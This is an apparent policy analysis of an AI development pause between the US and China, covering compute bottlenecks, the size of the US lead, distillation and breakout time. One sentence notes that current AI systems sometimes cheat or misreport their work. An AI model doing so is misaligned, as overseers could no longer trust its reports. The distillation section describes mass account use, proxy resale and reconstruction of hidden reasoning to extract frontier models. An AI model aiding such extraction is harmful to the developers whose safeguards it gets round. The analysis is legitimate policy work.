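|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 13.7 months |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit | 6.3 months |

In the first row r is −1, so the new pace is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Even an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace there, because the supply of chips would limit their work. In the other rows extra staff always help, but ten times the staff produces far less than ten times the research.

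### Estimates for AI laboratories

The first attempt to measure this elasticity at AI companies gave two incompatible answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute for each other.

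Their first model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58. By the formula above, ten times the staff would then multiply the pace by 4.6. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra staff would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

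The first result is also less stable than the second. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value of 0.89 would make staff and compute slight complements. The second result stays near or below zero in all their tests.

The data are weak for both models. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. The study also assumes, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true proportion changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second would be affected more, because fixing the proportion means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

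In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and do not offer a new elasticity. They cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and 90% on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. This is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure, though the two sources may define training differently. They suggest that laboratories settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A simpler option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

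Cunningham and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which uses the share of a company's research budget spent on staff to estimate how much research a small increase in staff would add. The method assumes that the company keeps its costs down. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 10% more staff would add about 3% more research. If the same relationship held for much larger increases, ten times the staff would produce 2.2 times the research, but nobody knows whether it would hold that far.

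Other researchers mostly assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out and treats compute only as a means of running automated researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, though some interviewees thought engineers could overcome it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the extent of the bottleneck "is not publicly established".

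Evidence from other industries suggests that chips would severely limit the effect of a surge in researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, discusses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that elasticity, with researchers and chips weighted equally (a = 0.5), ten times the staff would multiply the pace by about 2.4, and unlimited staff would multiply it by about six. Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI is higher, probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case ten times the staff would multiply the pace by 2.8 to 3.2.

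One of Forethought's arguments counts against Whitfill and Wu's second model. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought says it hasn't.

Its other reasons apply less well to a surge of human researchers. It notes that economists find higher elasticities over long periods, because organisations learn to use a new mix of inputs, and suggests that fast-thinking AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks. Human recruits would take much longer, so the lower, short-run elasticity better predicts what they would achieve in their first months. Given all this, ten times the staff might double or triple the pace of research, if the new staff were as good as the old and did not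 slow one another down.

### Duplicated work and untrained staff

Large groups of researchers often repeat one another's work. Two teams may test the same idea, or one may have nothing useful to do until the other has finished. The economist Charles Jones allows for this in his models of growth. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, the yearly improvement in algorithms is proportional to

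L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the current efficiency of algorithms, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. The exponent on labour, λ, describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, the rate is only 1.4 times as high.

Whitfill and Wu apply λ to labour and compute together, but leave measuring it to later work. If λ were 0.5, the gains in the first table would shrink from 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times to about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.1 times. Even if a state project reduced duplication between companies, it would probably increase duplication among the recruits, because they would all be looking for something to do at once.

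Newcomers also take up the time of people who already know the work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that everyone has more colleagues to consult. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 contains 4,950.

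If a programme with 4,000 experienced people took in 36,000 recruits, and each recruit needed a tenth of an experienced colleague's time, teaching them would occupy 3,600 of the 4,000 and research would almost stop. Training would probably take less time than this, since recruits can learn in groups and an AI model can explain unfamiliar code. Brooks was also writing about projects close to a deadline. If a pause lasted several years, the recruits would have time to make up for the work lost to training them, but in the first few months they might well slow the programme down.

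The quality of researchers may also matter more than their number. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a state would gain more from a few dozen exceptional researchers than from thousands of ordinary ones.

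### China's compute shortage

Chinese laboratory leaders say openly that they lack compute. eWeek reports that Lin Junyang of Alibaba, speaking at a conference in Beijing, estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at Zhipu, told the conference that the capability gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, though Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic.

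These leaders have a reason to stress the shortage, since they want more chips and more state support. But spending figures also suggest a shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies had to publish for their stock market listings. Epoch AI takes Anthropic's from press reports, which put its spending on training that year at $4.1 billion.

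The chip shortage affects research directly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same listings to show that companies use most of their development compute before the final training run, on testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models they never release. New researchers would compete for this compute. If a laboratory increased its staff tenfold without getting more chips, each person would have a tenth as much compute.

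Chinese chips have only partly filled the gap. RAND found in mid-2025 that companies had to ration compute and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips. A year later, Wu and colleagues inferred from job advertisements that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Zhipu says it trained an image generator entirely on domestic chips, but that model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest.

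But a government could move chips as well as people. Suppose companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers, which fits Lin's account of his own team, and the state orders them to divert half of that to research. Research compute would triple, from 20% of the total to 60%. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the staff and three times the compute would raise the pace 4.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for the extra staff alone.

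Diverting chips from serving customers to AI development is the strongest form of the mobilisation argument, though its proponents seldom mention it. Companies would have to turn away paying customers, and the diversion would interfere with Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy. Many of the diverted chips would also be domestic, and these are more useful for post-training and small experiments than for a large pretraining run. But thechips could be diverted without building a new factory, and much faster than tens of thousands of recruits could be trained.

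### Where more people could help most

The best counterargument is that researchers can get more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability in pretraining falls by two-thirds a year, and another that it falls by nine-tenths a year when all stages of training are included. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though their figure for o1 is speculative and DeepSeek had the advantage of following OpenAI.

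More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the staff would multiply the pace by 3.3 instead of 1.8 if the recruits doubled efficiency. The assumption that compute stays fixed is therefore too strict over a year or more.

But the companies with the most chips seem to find the best ways to save compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with researchers, notes that some new algorithms work in large models but fail in small ones, so a researcher limited to small experiments would miss them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language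 models based on the Transformer design, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. It credits DeepSeek with important inventions too, but sees no reason to expect laboratories with few chips to innovate faster than those with many.

*TasteVal* (2026) tested whether more thought can save compute by giving the AI model Claude Opus 5 a set of research tasks and varying how much it reasoned about its experiments. The highest reasoning setting used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the next highest, but cost 53% more in total. The uncertainty range for the efficiency ratio was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Across all the settings, more reasoning was associated with more efficient use of compute, which suggests that thought can replace some experiments.

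A large number of recruits could probably help soonest by producing training data. Qian says China's post-training data industry is at a very early stage compared with America's, and that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data and practice environments. Thousands of programmers, doctors and engineers could write problems and check answers without knowing how to train a model. The state would have to find people who know their subject and can set good problems, but few of them would need to have worked at the frontier. The laboratories would still need chips to train models on the data.

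Designing better chips would take too long. China's main difficulty is manufacturing them, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years. Improving the software for existing Chinese chips is more promising. RAND judged the domestic alternatives to CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips, too immature in 2025 to replace it fully. Wu and colleagues found ByteDance advertising for people to make models run better on chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon. If several thousand engineers made those chips reliable for large training runs, they would in effect increase China's supply of compute. They could succeed during a long pause, but would be very unlikely to within weeks.

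### When AI agents do the research

AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work that extra researchers would be mobilised to do. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In September Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform, around ten times outside estimates of its total staff. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic benefits from looking advanced. An agent may be doing a small coding job that would take a person an hour, so 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers.

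When AI agents can do research, the size of the research workforce depends partly on chips. Whitfill and Wu define this workforce as the number of people plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. The number of AI researchers rises with the stock of chips and the efficiency of the software, and falls with the compute each one needs. A country's population therefore no longer sets the limit on its research workforce. Running more AI researchers can leave less compute for testing their ideas, because the experiments use the same chips.

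Chan and colleagues, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that a single leading developer's present chips could run AI equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. This assumes expert-level AI at about today's running costs, which has not yet been achieved. Current systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But if the estimate proved right, all of China's roughly 50,000 AI researchers would add at most 5% to a workforce of one million.

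Until then, people could still stand in for missing agents. Suppose an American company's agents do the work of 20,000 researchers, and a Chinese rival with a tenth of the chips can run only enough agents to do the work of 2,000. A government could in principle make up the difference with 18,000 people, though it would have to find good ones and train them. If the American agents did the work of two million researchers and the Chinese agents the work of 200,000, the gap would be 1.8 million, and no government could find that many people. Mobilising people therefore matters less as agents improve.

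A surge of agents would also be much faster than a surge of people. The state would need to order companies to take chips from customers and run agents on them, which could take days. New copies of a model need no housing or security clearance, and each starts with everything the original learned in training. But they may duplicate one another's work even more than people do, because they tend to have similar ideas. Their quality would depend on the best model the country had.

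At present, a surge of researchers would probably speed up AI research without making progress accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would begin if each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the current gain is 9%, and they think it is rising. Above the 15% threshold, a modest advantage in chips could grow into a large advantage in capability.

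Epoch AI expects the use of AI agents for research to favour the companies with the most compute, which could run more and better agents and pull further ahead even if the ratio of their chips to their rivals' stayed the same. Those companies are now American, and they would give up that advantage if they stopped using agents for research in a unilateral pause.

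## What a US slowdown would do to the gap with China

The best American models are probably four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The effect of a slowdown on that lead depends on what American companies slow down. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, halving their compute might shrink it by about three months, and a complete stop could erase it in little more than half a year. These figures depend on how far Chinese companies rely on American models, because the more they rely on them, the more a US slowdown would slow them too.

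### How long the lead is

Epoch AI measures the American lead each day by taking the best Chinese model released so far and counting how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lead averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4 in May 2024, and never fell below four. This method uses public release dates, so it misses the time that American companies keep their best models in-house. A ChinaTalk writer guesses that this adds two months, which would make the average lead about nine months.

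NDTV reports that in mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute judged two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to be level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. But according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the institute's tests covered cyber skills, such as finding security flaws and carrying out whole attacks unaided. China may be closer in that field than in others.

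Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared the length of tasks each group can complete, using data from the research nonprofit METR. Most leading Chinese models are open and most American ones are closed, so the estimate is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Mozilla also campaigns for open models.

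The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's widely quoted finding that the gap had fallen to 2.7%, but this figure cannot be converted into months. It apparently comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 there and ByteDance's was rated 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference between ratings means little.

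By late November 2026 the US lead seemed to be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, suggested it could reach nine months and cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the Council on Foreign Relations had put the lead at six to eight months.

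All these estimates measure how long ago the United States was where China is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time China would need to reach today's American level. The safe length of a pause depends on the forward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only if China repeats American progress at the same speed, and it might not if it had fewer new American models to learn from.

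### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of the US lead comes from chips. According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the leading American laboratories' compute at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from added compute, this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch AI measures.

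A 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute is four doublings, so if it accounts for a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures agree. If a law halved American laboratories' compute, the ratio would fall to 8 to 1 and the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead.

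The table extends this to deeper cuts under two possible assumptions about distillation. It might always let China recover 6.5 months, or the whole gap if that is smaller, or it might always let China recover half the gap. All leads are in months.

| Cut in US compute | Ratio to China's | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
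| None | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Seven eighths | 2 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.6 |

The last column is probably more realistic for deep cuts, because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead.

This calculation assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months at any scale, and that there is a single cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A cap that stopped this growth would shrink the US lead by roughly another 3.25 months each time China's compute doubled. Companies might soften the effect of a cut by keeping compute for training and serving fewer customers.

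The arithmetic also seems to depend on both countries having equally good training methods. Capability has been rising as if compute doubled every 3.25 months, or grew about 13-fold a year. Computing power from chips alone has not grown that fast, so better methods must account for the rest. If China would get those methods later without American papers and products to learn from, 13 months understates how far behind it would be on its own.

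Other conversions of compute into lead time imply that a slowdown would shorten the US lead by more. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of lead, so halving the advantage would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the upper end, one halving would erase roughly all of today's lead.

The ratio is also in doubt. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses five. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fivefold advantage should give a lead of about 7.5 months. Compute alone would then explain the whole measured lead, and distillation almost none of it. But these figures cover whole countries, including chips that do other work. A comparison of leading laboratories is more relevant to the frontier,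 provided IFP has counted their chips correctly.

China's total compute is hard to estimate, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. China's total compute could therefore be nearly twice as large at the high end of that range as at the low end, a difference equivalent to about three months of the US lead.

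The United States can also lengthen its lead by cutting China's compute. Since 19 November 2026, certain data centres abroad have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Based on IFP's conversion of compute into time, losing the rented compute would set China back about 1.3 months. Losing both sources would set it back nearly three months, almost enough to offset a halving of American compute.

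Some companies would lose much more than average. A person familiar with Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to over a year if it loses all its overseas compute, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until 2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, Mint reports, so the new rule should affect them less at first.

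### What China gains by following

To distil a model, a company collects the model's answers to many questions, along with any reasoning it shows. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

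Distillation saves a follower much of the trial and error of post-training, because the follower can start from solutions that the leader's models have already produced. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the leader's chips generate the answers, and that once one Chinese developer has distilled a model, others can distil from that model.

Epoch AI reviewed the patchy evidence and guessed that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably does not close it. This is consistent with IFP's factor of four. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimated, in Hindustan Times, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

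Others think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from its own trial and error afterwards. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks the campaigns that Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation at all. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake.

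If these sceptics are right, a slowdown would shrink the US lead more, because China would continue at nearly its old speed. The Zyphra developer also thinks Chinese experts could write training data as good as distilled data, and that companies distil because it is much cheaper. This gives the mobilisation argument some support, because a state that lost access to American models could put thousands of doctors, programmers and mathematicians to work writing replacement data, though the laboratories would still need chips for training.

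American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, run programs that flag suspicious requests, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse on suspicion of distillation, and expects its measures to cost perhaps 5–7% of revenue. It says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

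Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these figures, and cutting the data by 90% may not cut the benefit by as much. A tenth of 180 million messages is 18 million, more than the 16 million that Anthropic complained about in February. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these stations also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on the result greatly improved other models.

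### Limits on compute or automated research

In ChinaTalk's first scenario for a slowdown, companies accept limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate research. According to ChinaTalk, this would erase a sizeable part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so even a large cut sets a company back only a few months. China's shortage of chips would also make it harder for Chinese companies to take advantage of the cut.

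A limit on automated research could reduce the US lead by more than a single cut in compute, which would set the US back a fixed number of months, because the lead would keep shrinking for as long as the limit lasted. If the limit made American progress a fifth slower than China's, a lead of 6.5 months would last almost three years. If automation later tripled the speed of research and only China used it, the same lead would be gone in just over three months. The second case is unlikely soon, because China would need enough chips to run all the AI agents doing the research.

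### Release delays

ChinaTalk expects its second scenario, a release delay, to preserve the real US lead and perhaps widen it. If drafting behind American models is worth about six months to Chinese companies, and American companies hold each model for six months longer before release, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

IFP's figures suggest a limit to this effect. Suppose Chinese models stay 6.5 months behind American releases, but never more than 13 months behind the real frontier, because China's own compute is enough to keep them that close. An extra delay of six months would then widen the real lead from 6.5 to 12.5 months, while customers would still see a gap of 6.5 months. An extra delay of a year would widen the real lead only to 13 months and shrink the visible gap to one month. American companies would then be selling models barely better than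 ones people can download free from China. ChinaTalk thinks American companies would lose business in either scenario, though not necessarily to Chinese companies.

Delaying a model's release does not protect it from theft. A spy who copies the weights of an unreleased model gets the leader's newest work immediately, and a longer delay gives spies more time to copy them. Resold access is less of a problem during a delay, because resellers can only offer models that someone outside the company can already use.

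Coding could be a more serious exception. When a developer uses Claude over the internet, Claude's reasoning can stay hidden, but the developer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese company can train on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and improve its own model by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, coding is the field where China has relied most on US models and come closest to the United States. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and it concentrated on coding agents.

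Gradient Flow disagrees and calls the American lead in coding agents large and not visibly closing. But Tom's Hardware reports that on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 was only about four points ahead. If ChinaTalk is right, a slowdown would have the least effect on Chinese progress in coding, the skill that matters most for building the next model because most AI research is software work.

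### Whether a follower can pass a leader that stops

Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. People who oppose a pause can reply that Chinese companies are able to advance without an American lead, because they have chips, experienced staff and inventions that American companies copy. Once they had a model as good as the best American one, they could build on it in their own training. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute can keep up for long, but accepts that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later.

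As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, if the United States stopped and China kept its present pace, China would catch up in 6.5 months with the help of distilling existing American models. Distillation could not take it past those models. China would need 13 months to reach the same level with its own compute, so it might stay roughly level for half a year before pulling ahead. A company that started its own trial-and-error training from a copied model would pull ahead sooner, perhaps much sooner. The safe length of a pause is therefore somewhere between 6.5 and 13 months, probably nearer the lower end. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the range would be 13 to 26 months.

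A surge of Chinese researchers would shorten the pause the US could safely take. If new staff doubled China's pace after one month, a generous assumption given the shortage of chips, the earlier formula gives a safe pause of 3.8 to 7 months. A three-month pause would still be safe in that case, but a one-year pause would not.

### How large a lead would be enough

The people in Washington who could not tell Qian how large a lead would be enough still wanted to widen it first, through stricter export controls and measures against distillation. They said the US would then be more comfortable with pacing. Qian concludes that the real answer is "the larger, the better", and that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. People worry about China's talent, electricity, data, sales, open models and use of AI throughout the economy, and treat each as a sign that China might win. Qian thinks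 most of these would matter little during a slowdown.

Public statements partly support Qian. 80,000 Hours recalls David Sacks's argument that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Trump cites a large lead as his reason for refusing to slow down. If small and large leads are both reasons to continue, the size of the lead can never justify slowing down.

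The reaction to Kimi K3 is weaker evidence. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said that everyone in American AI was now a little afraid, even though the US had been pulling further ahead for months. People in American AI had some reason to worry, since the UK's AI Security Institute soon reported that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed.

In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic names a lead of 12 to 24 months over China as a goal, but it does not promise to slow down further once the lead reaches that size. Amodei still wants the lead to be as large as possible.

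A pause needs a lead long enough to cover the pause itself, the time needed to restart, and any error in measuring the gap. If restarting takes two months and the measurement could be wrong by three, a six-month pause needs a lead of 11 months. That is longer than almost every estimate of today's lead, but shorter than the 13 months that IFP expects if distillation stopped. A one-year pause needs 17 months, so people who want a longer lead before pausing for a year may be right, and the risk of a Chinese surge would raise the required lead further. But a one-month pause needs a lead of only six months, which the United States already has by most measures. A larger lead would probably not persuade someone who rejects even a one-month pause because of China.

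## Whether a secret restart would be noticed in time

A mutual pause can survive cheating if the other side finds out and responds before the cheat gains a capability that matters strategically. The condition is

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the decision to cheat until the other government is confident enough to act. Response time covers that government's debate about what to do and the action itself, such as restarting its own training or cutting off supplies. If detection and response together take eight months and the cheating state needs ten to succeed (its breakout time), the pause holds. A rival's ability to assemble researchers quickly matters here only as far as it shortens breakout time.

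### Breakout time

A cheat can gather people and chips at the same time, but needs both before serious work can start. So

breakout time = the longer of staffing time and chip time + research and training time.

The table assumes that research and training together take six months. That is fast, since Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra alone probably took four to six months.

| | Staff assembled in six months | Staff assembled in three weeks |
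|---|---|---|
| Chips take a year to obtain | 18 months | 18 months |
| Chips already installed for inference, one week to reassign | 12 months | 6.7 months |

Faster staffing doesn't help a state that needs a year to obtain chips, because the new researchers would be left waiting for the hardware. But if the state already has chips running finished models for customers, staffing speed can decide the outcome. Suppose the other side needs eight months to detect a restart and respond. It would have four months to spare if the state staffed slowly, but would be more than a month too late if the state staffed in three weeks.

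Both countries are now closer to the second row, since they have many chips that serve customers but could also train models. The hardwired pause would replace those chips with ones that cannot train models, so a country that cheated would eventually be in the first row.

The formula omits that researchers can start on a few chips before the rest arrive and that a larger staff can shorten the research. If the six months consist of two months of research and four of training, doubling the pace of research saves only one month, because the length of the training run depends on the chips. A country may also not need a surge. China already has a few thousand people who have trained frontier models, and a pause would leave many of them employed on permitted work at the same companies.

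### How the window shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how breakout time changes as a pause goes on. In the model, the leader is six months ahead of a follower that gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

Neither country's capability changes while both comply, but both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the model. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible capability gap between the countries had not changed.

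There is even less time to notice a secret restart when the two countries are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months. If the countries start with equal capability, one that cheats moves ahead immediately, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive.

The figures in months are illustrative. Gan takes the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and much of the window's shrinkage comes from his assumption that compute keeps growing. A pause that stopped production of training chips would remove most of that growth. But better training methods would have a similar effect to more chips, so the window would probably still shrink, only more slowly.

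### The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors. The last Soviet test before the break was on 3 November. On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and tested a bomb on 1 September. By 4 November it had conducted 59 tests, according to the official Russian count, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

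Western instruments could detect large explosions almost at once, but Washington had not expected the Soviet series. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on 15 September. But nearly all the Soviet tests were in the atmosphere, and the United States did not start its own atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. The delay was partly because Kennedy was reluctant to resume and partly because the organisation that ran tests in the Pacific had shrunk during the moratorium.

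The Soviet Union therefore finished a nine-week series long before the United States could match it. But the tests were not decisive. The United States still had far more nuclear weapons, and in August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. Breaking an AI pause could do more damage if even a short lead in AI is as valuable as some people in Washington believe.

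Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The episode also shows the value of staying ready to restart. A country that let its training teams break up during an AI pause would take longer to respond, and better detection would not restore those teams.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it but expanded its own weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 staff at its peak, and estimates for the whole programme, including military laboratories, reach 60,000. These figures come largely from defectors.

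The cover was convincing because much of it was true. Biopreparat did make medicines, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Managers told staff only what they needed to know, so many staff did not understand what their work was for. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected otherwise but could not prove it, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation.

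The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than 14 years. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials denied the programme existed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

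Biopreparat is the strongest historical evidence that a state can hide tens of thousands of scientists and technicians from a treaty partner. If it had 30,000 staff throughout those years, it produced one senior defector in about five million person-months. At that rate, a secret AI project with 20,000 people would produce one about every 22 years. This is a good reason not to rely on defectors alone, although a single case from a country with closed borders cannot give a reliable rate, and today's AI researchers travel and change jobs far more freely.

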